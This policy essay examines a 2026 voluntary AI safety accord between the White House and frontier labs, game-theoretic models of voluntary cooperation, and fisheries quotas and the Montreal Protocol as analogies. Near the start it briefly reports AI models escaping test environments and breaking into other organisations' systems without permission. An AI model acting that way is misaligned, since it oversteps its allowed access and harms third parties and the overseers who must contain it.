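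On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

A series of accidents added to the pressure. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk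 of xAI soon supported the idea. Later that month, Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House.

### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

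1. Internal controls "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", where alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
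4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

Most of this takes place inside the company. The main exception is the outside auditor, who reports to the company's own board. The accord names no auditors, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026). Internal checks do little if executives ignore them. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A board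 committee could help in such a case if its directors were willing to overrule the executives.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He did plan a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). At the same meeting he backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which would give the companies more compute to race with.

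Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the whole approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger, because the American people bear the costs of the companies' unsafe decisions. Economists call such costs externalities, and the accord does not make companies pay them.

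### What the signatories have done since

Two signatories have gone further on outside evaluation than the accord required. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

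Better evaluation has not led to a slowdown. On 5 November METR estimated, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The assessment is still an advance towards companies being able to monitor each other, which matters because secret acceleration undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord does not require anyone to act on such a finding.

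Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary commitments to "human-centred" AI development. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces them to a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland two months earlier.

Amodei meanwhile moved on to proposing binding rules. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for frontier labs with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Governments could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

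Unlike anything in the accord, the waiting period limits speed directly. By Gan's estimate of the benefit of each extra month, finishing the takeoff three months later would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 68 percent. Requiring a wait at every large step in capability could reduce the risk further. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. Trump opposes new AI legislation, and at the time of the accord the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force.

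### A model of voluntary agreements

Voluntary codes were common in AI long before the accord. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, cite a survey that found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI research, 88 percent of them released since 2016. They also cite a study that found codes of ethics had virtually no influence on how people in the technology industry behaved. They built a game to work out when such codes might succeed, in which players give something up by following a code and are not punished for breaking it.

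In the game, a population of 100 people forms groups of N members at random. Each member starts with an endowment b and can cooperate by following the agreed rule, at a cost of a fraction c of the endowment, or defect and pay nothing. The agreement succeeds if the share of cooperators in the group reaches a threshold p*. If it fails, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment, including those who cooperated. Both r and m stand for what members believe about the danger, which may differ from the truth. The expected payoffs are

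cooperator: b(1 − c) if the agreement succeeds, b(1 − rm − c) if it fails

defector: b if the agreement succeeds, b(1 − rm) if it fails.

In an example with an endowment of 1, a cost of 0.1, an expected loss from failure (r times m) of 0.4 and a threshold of 60 percent, a group of five needs three cooperators.

| | Three or more cooperate | Fewer than three cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | 0.9 | 0.5 |
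| Payoff to a defector | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Defectors earn 0.1 more in both columns, so a member gains by cooperating only if that turns failure into success, which happens when exactly two of the other four cooperate. The member then gives up 0.1 to avoid a loss of 0.4. If q is the chance of being decisive, cooperating is worthwhile when 0.4q is greater than 0.1, so q has to exceed one quarter, or c/(rm) in general.

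If a share x of the population cooperates, the chance that exactly two of four others do is

q = 6x²(1 − x)².

This is above one quarter when x is between about 29 and 71 percent. With fewer cooperators, the agreement will probably fail whatever one member does, and with more, it will probably succeed without that member's help, which creates the usual temptation to free-ride.

In a group of 20 that needs 12 cooperators, a member is decisive only if exactly 11 of the other 19 cooperate. The chance of that is at most 18 percent, whatever the level of cooperation. A member can never expect to gain by cooperating, although every member would be better off if all 20 did.

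Rather than calculate these odds, a randomly chosen person in LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations compares payoffs with another and sometimes copies the other's strategy. Someone who earns 0.1 less than the other person has a 62 percent chance of copying, and someone who earns 0.1 more still has a 38 percent chance. People also occasionally switch strategies at random.

Leaving that randomness aside, the tipping point for groups of five comes when 29 percent of the population cooperates. Cooperation dies out if it starts below that share, and if it starts above, it moves towards 71 percent, where about 86 percent of groups succeed. A campaign that briefly persuades a third of the population to cooperate could therefore have a lasting effect in small groups, but in groups of 20 cooperation would fade again.

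Changing the expected loss or the cost of cooperating can matter as much as changing the group's size. If the expected loss rises to 0.8, a member of a group of 20 needs only a one-in-eight chance of being decisive, and cooperating is worthwhile when about 48 to 67 percent of the population does it. If the cost instead doubles to 0.2, the chance has to exceed one half, and it never does in a group of five. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that voluntary agreements should start in small groups, ask little of members and address a danger they take seriously.

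### How the accord fits the model

With only six signatories, a 60 percent threshold would require four to cooperate. Each would have a reason to do so if each of its rivals was between about 42 and 76 percent likely to cooperate. But one reckless company may be able to cause a catastrophe, in which case the right threshold is all six. Each company is then decisive only if the other five all cooperate. With the same cost and loss, it keeps its promise if it thinks each of them is more than 76 percent likely to do the same. Requiring all six makes the agreement harder to start, but once all six cooperate, none gains by leaving.

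The accord is also cheap compared with a slowdown. Auditors and board committees cost little beside data centres, and a company can satisfy the terms without giving up its place in the race. That also limits what the accord can achieve. In the model, reaching the threshold removes the danger completely. If full compliance instead cut the expected loss only from 0.4 to 0.35, a company whose contribution was decisive would avoid just 0.05 of expected loss, too little to justify contributing 0.1. Audits might cost less than 0.05, so companies may well carry them out, but most of the danger would remain.

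Gan's model gives a reason to expect that, since its labs keep racing when they have to do more safety work but face no limit on speed. Audits could still help safety research advance faster, which Fudenberg and Koh find makes pacing easier to sustain. In their model, however, companies could still race if they thought the danger was low enough, even if safety research advanced almost as fast as they could develop AI.

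The signatories appear to disagree about how great the danger is. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Huang told reporters at the White House that innovation and safety did not conflict. Public remarks are weak evidence of what executives believe. But a company that expects little harm if the agreement fails has little reason to accept a stricter one.

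LaCroix and Mohseni had researchers, laboratories and university departments in mind, and several of their assumptions fit rival companies badly. In their model, all members have the same endowment and give up the same amount to cooperate, whereas a company in the lead has more to lose from a delay than one that is already behind. Failure harms only the group in which it occurs, but an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. The amount a member gives up also doesn't depend on what others do, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and would lose much less if its rivals slowed down too. The model therefore probably understates how hard it is to begin a joint slowdown and overstates how tempting it is to abandon one that rivals are visibly keeping.

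LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that everyone who promises to cooperate does, so their model needs no auditors. It also has no punishments or reputations. If defectors faced a penalty of slightly more than 0.1, cooperating would be the better choice in groups of any size, even for a member with no chance of being decisive.

Companies do face some penalties outside the accord. OpenAI is being sued in a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's prospectus lists "significant and unpredictable legal claims" as a risk. Customers may also leave a company that breaks a public promise. These pressures work best against harm that people can see and trace to one company. They do little to deter a company from training its next model too quickly, because outsiders may never find out that it did.

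### Who gains from a slowdown

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), and critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable, because evaluators and board committees are a heavier burden for a company with 50 employees than for one with 50,000, and a limit on speed can keep the leading companies ahead. In most industries, rivals that agreed to release new products more slowly would be forming a cartel.

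In early August the White House and large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government would not publish the rules and that smaller labs were unhappy. The September accord places no burden on outsiders, but its signatories will meet to write standards that may later become law. The critics will have a strong case if the signatories write them without involving smaller companies, universities or the public.

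Amodei responds that strict rules should apply only at the frontier. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he has repeatedly argued for fewer regulatory hurdles for small companies that are not building the most capable models. That would help most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with the leaders. Whether a rule protects incumbents depends more on its details than on its sponsor's motives. An expensive licence for every developer would protect them. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would hurt the leading company most and give the others time to catch up, so a leader that only wanted protection from competition would have little reason to support it.

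A rule can also enrich its supporters and still make the world safer. Gan finds that, in important cases, fewer competing companies means less danger, and so do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The concentration that critics worry about is therefore partly how a slowdown would work. But protection from newcomers would also make a place at the frontier more valuable, which would give companies more reason to race for it. A law that slowed the industry would be easier to defend if it also gave the public part of the profits.

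### Rivals abroad

The other common objection is that American restraint would let foreign developers win. Amodei also speaks of winning; Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes him as saying at the White House that "we can win safely".

Whether foreign rivals defeat the purpose of a slowdown depends on where the danger comes from. If any careless developer could cause a catastrophe and one abroad will never cooperate, no American company can determine whether one happens, and in LaCroix and Mohseni's model none would make sacrifices to slow down. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a country that is behind adds no danger until it catches up, so the leader can slow down for as long as its lead lasts.

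Amodei thinks the United States has such a lead. In January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He concluded that democracies should not help China's AI industry during that time. But a lead in chip production does not guarantee an equal lead in models, because developers can rent chips in other countries, learn from published research and find ways to train good models with less compute.

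Even a six-month lead would allow one wait of 60 to 90 days, although repeated waits could use it up. But it is far shorter than the nearly six years that labs take under Gan's common rule, and a slowdown that long would require rival states to cooperate. They would have to admit inspectors, as they do under nuclear treaties, or find another way to check that nobody was secretly pressing ahead.

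## Fisheries: when shared stocks collapse and when they recover

The White House accord is barely two months old, so nobody can yet tell whether it will work. Fisheries have much longer records. Governments have limited some catches since the early twentieth century, and researchers can compare thousands of fisheries under different rules. Fish are also the standard example of a common-pool resource.

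### The collapse of the northern cod

The northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign trawlers took most of that. In 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles and sent most foreign boats away. From then on, one government could set a limit and decide who fished in nearly all of the cod's range. The stock grew again in the 1980s and then almost vanished within a few years.

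Inshore fishers in small boats gave the first warnings when their catches shrank in the mid-1980s. Government scientists relied heavily on the catch rates of offshore trawlers, which stayed high. Cod gather in dense shoals, and a trawler with good sonar can find the last shoals almost as easily as the first, so its catch rate may not fall until very few fish remain.

In 1989 the scientists concluded that they had badly overestimated the stock, and advised a limit of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, down from 266,000 the year before, because ministers feared that a deeper cut would close fish plants in towns with little other work. An independent panel recommended 190,000 tonnes in 1990, and the government again allowed somewhat more. It closed the fishery in July 1992. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks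 rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*.

Unlike Hardin's herders, Canada's fishers had a government that limited their catch. The government still let the catch stay too high, because a cut would certainly do immediate harm, while estimates of the danger to the stock were disputed.

Fishing was not the only cause. The sea turned extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the death rate of adult cod from causes other than fishing rose from below 0.4 a year to a peak of 2.5 between about 1992 and 1994. Without fishing, two-thirds of the fish survive a year at a rate of 0.4, compared with only 8 percent at 2.5. The stock was being fished so heavily that it could not easily withstand several bad years in a row.

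### A recovery, with reservations

The moratorium lasted until 2024, although small inshore fisheries continued in most years. By the start of 2026 the spawning stock had reached an estimated 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier. The department now estimates a 70 percent probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone", and in June the government raised quotas by 55 percent, as VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) reported.

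*Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery*, from the conservation group Oceana Canada, attributes the stock's better status largely to lower benchmarks and an upward revision of its estimated size. The department's scientists concede that they have repeatedly lowered their estimate of how many cod the sea would hold at the most productive level of fishing. Both thresholds are fractions of that number, so the stock's rating has improved faster than the stock has grown. Still, growth of 60 percent in two years is substantial if the estimates are right.

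Fishers have been returning fewer of the tags that scientists attach to cod than would be expected from the larger catches, and nobody knows why. The scientists left the tagging data since 2020 out of their calculation because it conflicted with the surveys and catch records. They estimate a 36 percent chance that the stock will shrink by 2029 if catches stay at the 2025–26 level, and a 44 percent chance if catches rise by half.

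Neighbouring stocks have done much worse. Cod south of Newfoundland have been in the department's "Critical Zone" since 2000, and *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, November 2026) reported no sign of recovery. In the northern Gulf of St Lawrence, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 30 percent of the Critical Zone's upper limit. The government will not authorise a commercial fishery targeting that stock before 2029.

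### Taking turns at Alanya

Ostrom described an inshore fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about a hundred fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s members of the local cooperative worked out a rota. They listed everyone entitled to fish and every fishing spot, with enough space between spots that nets at one did not block the fish from reaching the next. Each September the fishers drew lots for their starting spots. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that.

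Under the rota, nobody gained by getting up earlier or buying a stronger engine. The rota was also easy to enforce, because a fisher who took someone else's turn at a good spot would meet that person there. But it did not limit the total catch. It also needed a group small enough for people to recognise each other, and a way to exclude outsiders. Excluding outsiders is one of the most common rules in community-run inshore fisheries, according to a study quoted in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010).

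### Why a catch limit can start a race

On the open ocean, governments usually begin by setting a total allowable catch. Everyone with a licence may fish until the fleet has landed that amount, and then the season closes. If managers choose the limit well and close the season in time, the stock is safe, but no crew owns any part of the limit until it has caught the fish.

Suppose 100 boats share a catch limit of 1,000 tonnes and each can land one tonne a day. The season lasts ten days, and each boat lands 10 tonnes. If one owner buys a boat that catches twice as much per day, the fleet lands 101 tonnes a day, the season ends after 9.9 days, and that owner lands 19.8 tonnes. The other 99 boats each land a tenth of a tonne less than before. If the other owners all buy faster boats too, the season lasts five days and each boat lands 10 tonnes again, but every owner has paid for a more expensive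 boat.

The spending can go a long way. Let R be the value of the whole catch, k one boat's daily capacity, K the capacity of the fleet and c the cost of a unit of capacity. An owner earns

R × k/K − c × k.

With n identical owners, each keeps adding capacity until the fleet's total spending, cK, reaches R(n − 1)/n. Three owners would spend two-thirds of the value of the catch on trying to outfish each other, and a hundred would spend 99 percent of it. The limit protects the fish in this example, but the fishers still waste most of the catch's value competing for it.

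Alaska's halibut season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to 25 days in 1980, according to *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018). By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing to fish during openings that totalled two or three days a year. An official of the commission that regulates halibut described it to the Los Angeles Times (1992) as "chaotic", "crazy" and "blood and guts". Crews went out in bad weather because they could not afford to miss a day, and they abandoned gear that went on killing fish. Buyers had to freeze a year's supply at once, which kept prices low.

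The race also made the catch limit less effective. Managers had to guess how much thousands of boats would land in 24 hours, and the fleet regularly took too much. In the years before the rules changed, halibut catches exceeded the limit by up to 7.6 percent in some areas. Catches of sablefish, a deep-water species fished in a similar race, exceeded the limit by up to 27 percent.

### Dividing the limit

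In 1995 the US government divided both limits among individual owners. Someone with 0.1 percent of the quota shares in an area may land 0.1 percent of that year's limit there, whenever they like, and can sell the shares within certain rules. Economists call these individual transferable quotas, which are one type of catch share. A faster boat no longer brings its owner more fish, so owners do best with the cheapest boat that can land their quota.

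Kotlarov found that seasons have since averaged 145 days and halibut catches have averaged 6 percent below the limit. Deaths at sea fell significantly. The amount of halibut killed by lost gear fell from an estimated 1.8 million pounds a year to about 180,000 pounds.

Halibut was an extreme case. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* compares 39 American catch-share fisheries with similar fisheries that did not adopt shares at the same time. On average, fishers with shares took about one month longer to land 80 percent of the catch. In a few fisheries the season became shorter, perhaps because crews hurried to catch cheap species so they would have more time for valuable ones.

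Shares should also give owners a reason to protect the stock, since a share is worth more as the stock grows, but an owner can still gain by cheating. Someone with 0.1 percent of the shares who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps all the proceeds and bears only a thousandth of the damage to later catches. This is the same externality as in Hardin's pasture, so someone has to count the catch. In Alaska, crews give notice before they land, registered buyers record what they purchase, and an electronic system subtracts each landing from the owner's account.

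### Do quotas prevent collapse?

The best-known test of tradable quotas is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008). It covers 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had adopted such quotas by the end. It counts a fishery as collapsed if its catch has fallen below 10 percent of its previous peak. By this definition, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the proportion among quota fisheries was about half that among the rest.

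Governments did not assign quotas at random, though. Most quota schemes were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which may also manage fisheries well in other ways. Costello and colleagues therefore compared quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or of the same genus or species. The difference shrank from 13.7 to about 7 percentage points. Each additional year under quotas lowered the probability of collapse by roughly half a point, about enough to offset the upward trend elsewhere.

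In *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, Isaksen and Richter (2018) questioned the earlier study because the state of a stock can influence policy as well as the reverse. A government may introduce quotas because a fishery is doing well and there are profits to share, or because it is in trouble. They found that fisheries that later adopted quotas had already been developing differently from those that did not. The earlier study also could not separate the effect of dividing a catch limit into quotas from the effect of having a limit, and it inferred the health of a stock from catches, which depend on the rules as well as on how many fish there are.

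They tried to address the first problem by looking at whether a country used quotas for other things, such as forests, water or pollution. That reflects how much a government favours quotas in general and should have little to do with the state of a particular fish stock. Quotas still reduced the probability of collapse, by around 7 to 8 percent in their main estimate. The benefit took about a decade to appear and reached 21 percent after 26 years. It was larger where quotas were tradable and the law protected ownership well. Some doubt remains, because countries that favour quotas may also have more competent governments in general.

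Studies that measure fish stocks directly are less favourable to quotas. Isaksen and Richter found a similar pattern in the small set of stocks with such data, but it was not statistically significant. Earlier studies they review found that stocks sometimes grew and sometimes shrank after quotas, and that quotas made catches steadier without raising the average stock. One later study found that quotas helped overfished stocks but not healthy ones. Alaska is consistent with these mixed results, since halibut and sablefish were both near historic lows in 2018, after 23 years of quotas.

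The evidence for the catch limit itself is stronger. Since 1996, American law has required managers to cut the catch when a stock falls below a scientific threshold, and to rebuild the stock within ten years where biology allows. Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, compared depleted American stocks with European ones, which had no such requirement for most of the period. The rebuilding plans raised the American stocks by 52 percent relative to the European ones. Managers usually enforced the limits through permits, closures and gear restrictions, and less often through individual quotas. Stocks recovered more where fishers kept to the limits, but fishers in New England often exceeded them.

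Together, the studies suggest that a low enough catch limit, properly enforced, protects fish stocks, and that dividing the limit among fishers mainly keeps them from racing each other. Division may also help protect the limit, since crews who are not racing are easier to count and have less reason to lobby for a larger catch.

Worldwide, many fish stocks have neither a sound catch limit nor anyone to enforce it. The latest assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), with data for 2023, classes 62.4 percent of marine stocks as sustainably fished and 37.6 percent as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The FAO's 2025 review put the sustainable share at 64.5 percent, but the new assessment covers more stocks, which may explain part of the fall. Sustainable stocks supplied a larger share of the catch, 72.6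 percent by weight, because large and valuable fisheries tend to be better managed. An FAO official told Mongabay that illegal fishing mattered less than "insufficient management".

Tuna cross borders, so no single government can protect them. Even so, 87 percent of tuna and similar stocks were sustainable in 2021, an encouraging result for treaties. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, credits this to plans that fishing countries carry out through regional organisations.

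### Testing Ostrom's principles

Communities that manage their own fisheries rarely appear in global catch databases, so the evidence on them comes from case studies. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. They took 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which of Ostrom's design principles it followed. The table gives their counts for six features. The totals differ because many cases lacked information on at least one feature.

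| Feature | Successes with it | Successes without it | Failures with it | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Members' costs match their benefits | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Somebody monitors | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Penalties rise with the offence | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Small institutions nest inside larger ones | 27 | 4 | 13 | 7 |

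Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The most useful result is the contrast between the two rows on monitoring. Ten communities failed despite having monitors, but only one failed where the monitors answered to the users. In Nepal, for example, villagers at one forest paid and supervised their own guards. At another, the local authorities paid the guards, and users were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

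These are correlations in published case studies, and researchers may prefer to write about striking successes and failures. Cause and effect can also be reversed, as with quotas. One study of 95 Indian forests found that forests with guards were in worse condition, because villagers hired guards once trees were disappearing.

### Who received the fish

Alaska's quota shares were given free to people who had owned or leased boats that landed halibut or sablefish between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to past catches. Crew members received nothing for their work on those boats. Federal law at the time prohibited an auction. People who entered the fishery later had to buy shares. Kotlarov describes the free allocation as a windfall for the first holders, equal to the expected value of all future catches under their shares.

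Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* reports that sales reduced the number of halibut quota holders from about 5,500 to 4,420 within a few years. The rules were meant to keep owners on their own boats, but in 2016 hired skippers landed more than 37 percent of the halibut caught under the quotas that carried this rule. Some remote villages lost quota, landings and the related jobs. The program did make fishing more efficient, and a government could have taken part of the gains for the public through fees or an auction, but existing fishers can block the reform. *An international view on correcting the whimsies of US fisheries policy*, published in Choices, points out that New Zealand and Denmark also had to favour existing fishers to win acceptance.

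The promise of free shares can make the race for fish worse before it ends. Alaska's regulators approved the plan in 1991 but did not start it until 1995, and new boats joined the fishery in between, hoping their late catches would count toward shares.

### From catch limits to compute limits

Suppose governments capped the total compute that frontier labs could use for training each year. If the cap worked like a simple catch limit, labs would buy as many chips as they could and start training on 1 January, before their rivals used up the allowance. Giving each lab a share would prevent that. But if labs expected shares to follow past use, they would have a reason to train as much as possible now, just as the latecomers in Alaska had a reason to fish. Free shares would also give the leading companies a very valuable asset, so an auction or an equal allocation would be easier to justify.

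Somebody would have to measure how much compute AI labs use. Fisheries managers can check crews' catch reports against buyers' records. Chip makers and cloud companies could provide similar records for AI, but these would help only if the regulator could compare them with the labs' own figures and if hidden data centres were hard to build.

Fixed shares of compute would reduce racing among AI labs less than catch shares reduced it among Alaska's halibut boats. A halibut landed in October is worth about as much as one landed in March, but in the race models the first lab to finish may win most of the prize. Labs would also still compete to get more from their shares by improving their algorithms, which a cap on compute would not directly limit. Restrictions also push activity elsewhere. Frank and Oremus found that when American managers cut the catch of depleted stocks, boats moved to healthier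 ones and the country imported more seafood.

Fisheries and AI differ most in what happens after a mistake. Fisheries managers can set a limit, survey the stock and lower the limit if the fish decline. Canada's managers had measurements and three years' warning before the northern cod fishery closed, and the stock has had more than thirty years to grow back. With AI there may be no such warning, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to set a lower limit. A cap on AI would therefore have to be strict enough before anyone could show that it was necessary, which is the kind of decision Canada's ministers put off in 1989.

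## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits and a fund to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Although Canada could set a cod limit for its own waters, no country acting alone can protect the ozone above its territory. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every country in the United Nations.

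The best-known of these gases are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers liked them for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they aren't flammable or poisonous. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs spread around the planet on the way up, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it escapes. A country that gave them up would bear the full cost of doing so but share the benefit with everyone, including free riders that kept using CFCs.

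British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. These governments did more than Canada's ministers did about the cod, though they had weaker evidence. The treaty's preamble describes its limits as "precautionary measures".

### How the treaty works

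The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987) sets separate limits on each country's production and consumption of CFCs. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government needs figures only from a few chemical plants and from customs, and doesn't have to inspect refrigerators. The limits weight each gas by the harm it does to the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-11, once common in foam, counts as one tonne, and a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8. Countries can also transfer production allowances to each other, much as Alaska's fishers can sell quota.

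The first limits were modest, as the original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* shows. *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, gives the schedule for developing countries.

| CFC schedule | Freeze | Cuts | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries, as agreed in 1987 | Mid-1989, at the 1986 level | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
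| Richer countries, as later tightened | Mid-1989, at the 1986 level | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |
| Developing countries | Mid-1999, at the average for 1995–97 | 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007 | 2010 |

The protocol backs up its limits with trade measures. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A non-member that kept to the limits and supplied its data could be exempt, so the penalty was for using the gases rather than for failing to sign.

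Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled gases per person could delay each step by ten years. They had done little to cause the problem, and people in many of them were just beginning to buy refrigerators.

Since 1991 the Multilateral Fund has also paid developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the amount compliance adds to what they would otherwise spend. Richer countries finance the fund according to the scale used for their United Nations dues. It pays for converting factories, buying patents, training technicians and retiring equipment early. Developing and richer countries have balanced representation on its executive committee. A developing country that cannot comply for lack of money or technology can notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

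Finally, the parties can tighten the limits on gases already listed without negotiating a new treaty. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years. If the parties then can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the decision binds all of them, including those that voted against it. Under the 1987 rule, that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of these gases, which gave the heaviest users great power. It now has to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Adding a gas to the list requires an amendment to the treaty, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

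### Why countries joined

Limits on members don't stop other countries from free-riding. They can even encourage it, because factories may move to countries without limits and export from there. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade measures solved this problem. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains his view that each new member shrank the market open to countries outside, until staying out cost more than joining.

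An example shows why the number of treaty members matters. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs each country 20 more than it gains from its own cut, and trade in the affected goods is worth 1 with each partner. Without trade measures, a country loses 20 by joining, whatever the others do, so none joins. This can happen even if all 100 would be better off if everyone joined.

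Now suppose members stop trading with non-members. If 59 other countries have joined, a country can trade with those 59 by joining or with the remaining 40 by staying out. Joining gains it 19 in trade, just short of the 20 it costs. With 60 other members the choice is between 60 partners and 39, so joining gains it 21 and is worthwhile. Each further member makes the case stronger. In general, with N countries, n other members, a net cost c and trade worth g per partner, joining pays when

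g × (2n − N + 1) > c.

The example has two equilibria, one where nobody joins and one where everybody does. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue more generally, in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, that linking trade to public goods produces at best a coordination game, so countries still have to expect each other to join. If trade in the example were worth only 0.2 per partner, no country would gain by joining, not even the last one left outside.

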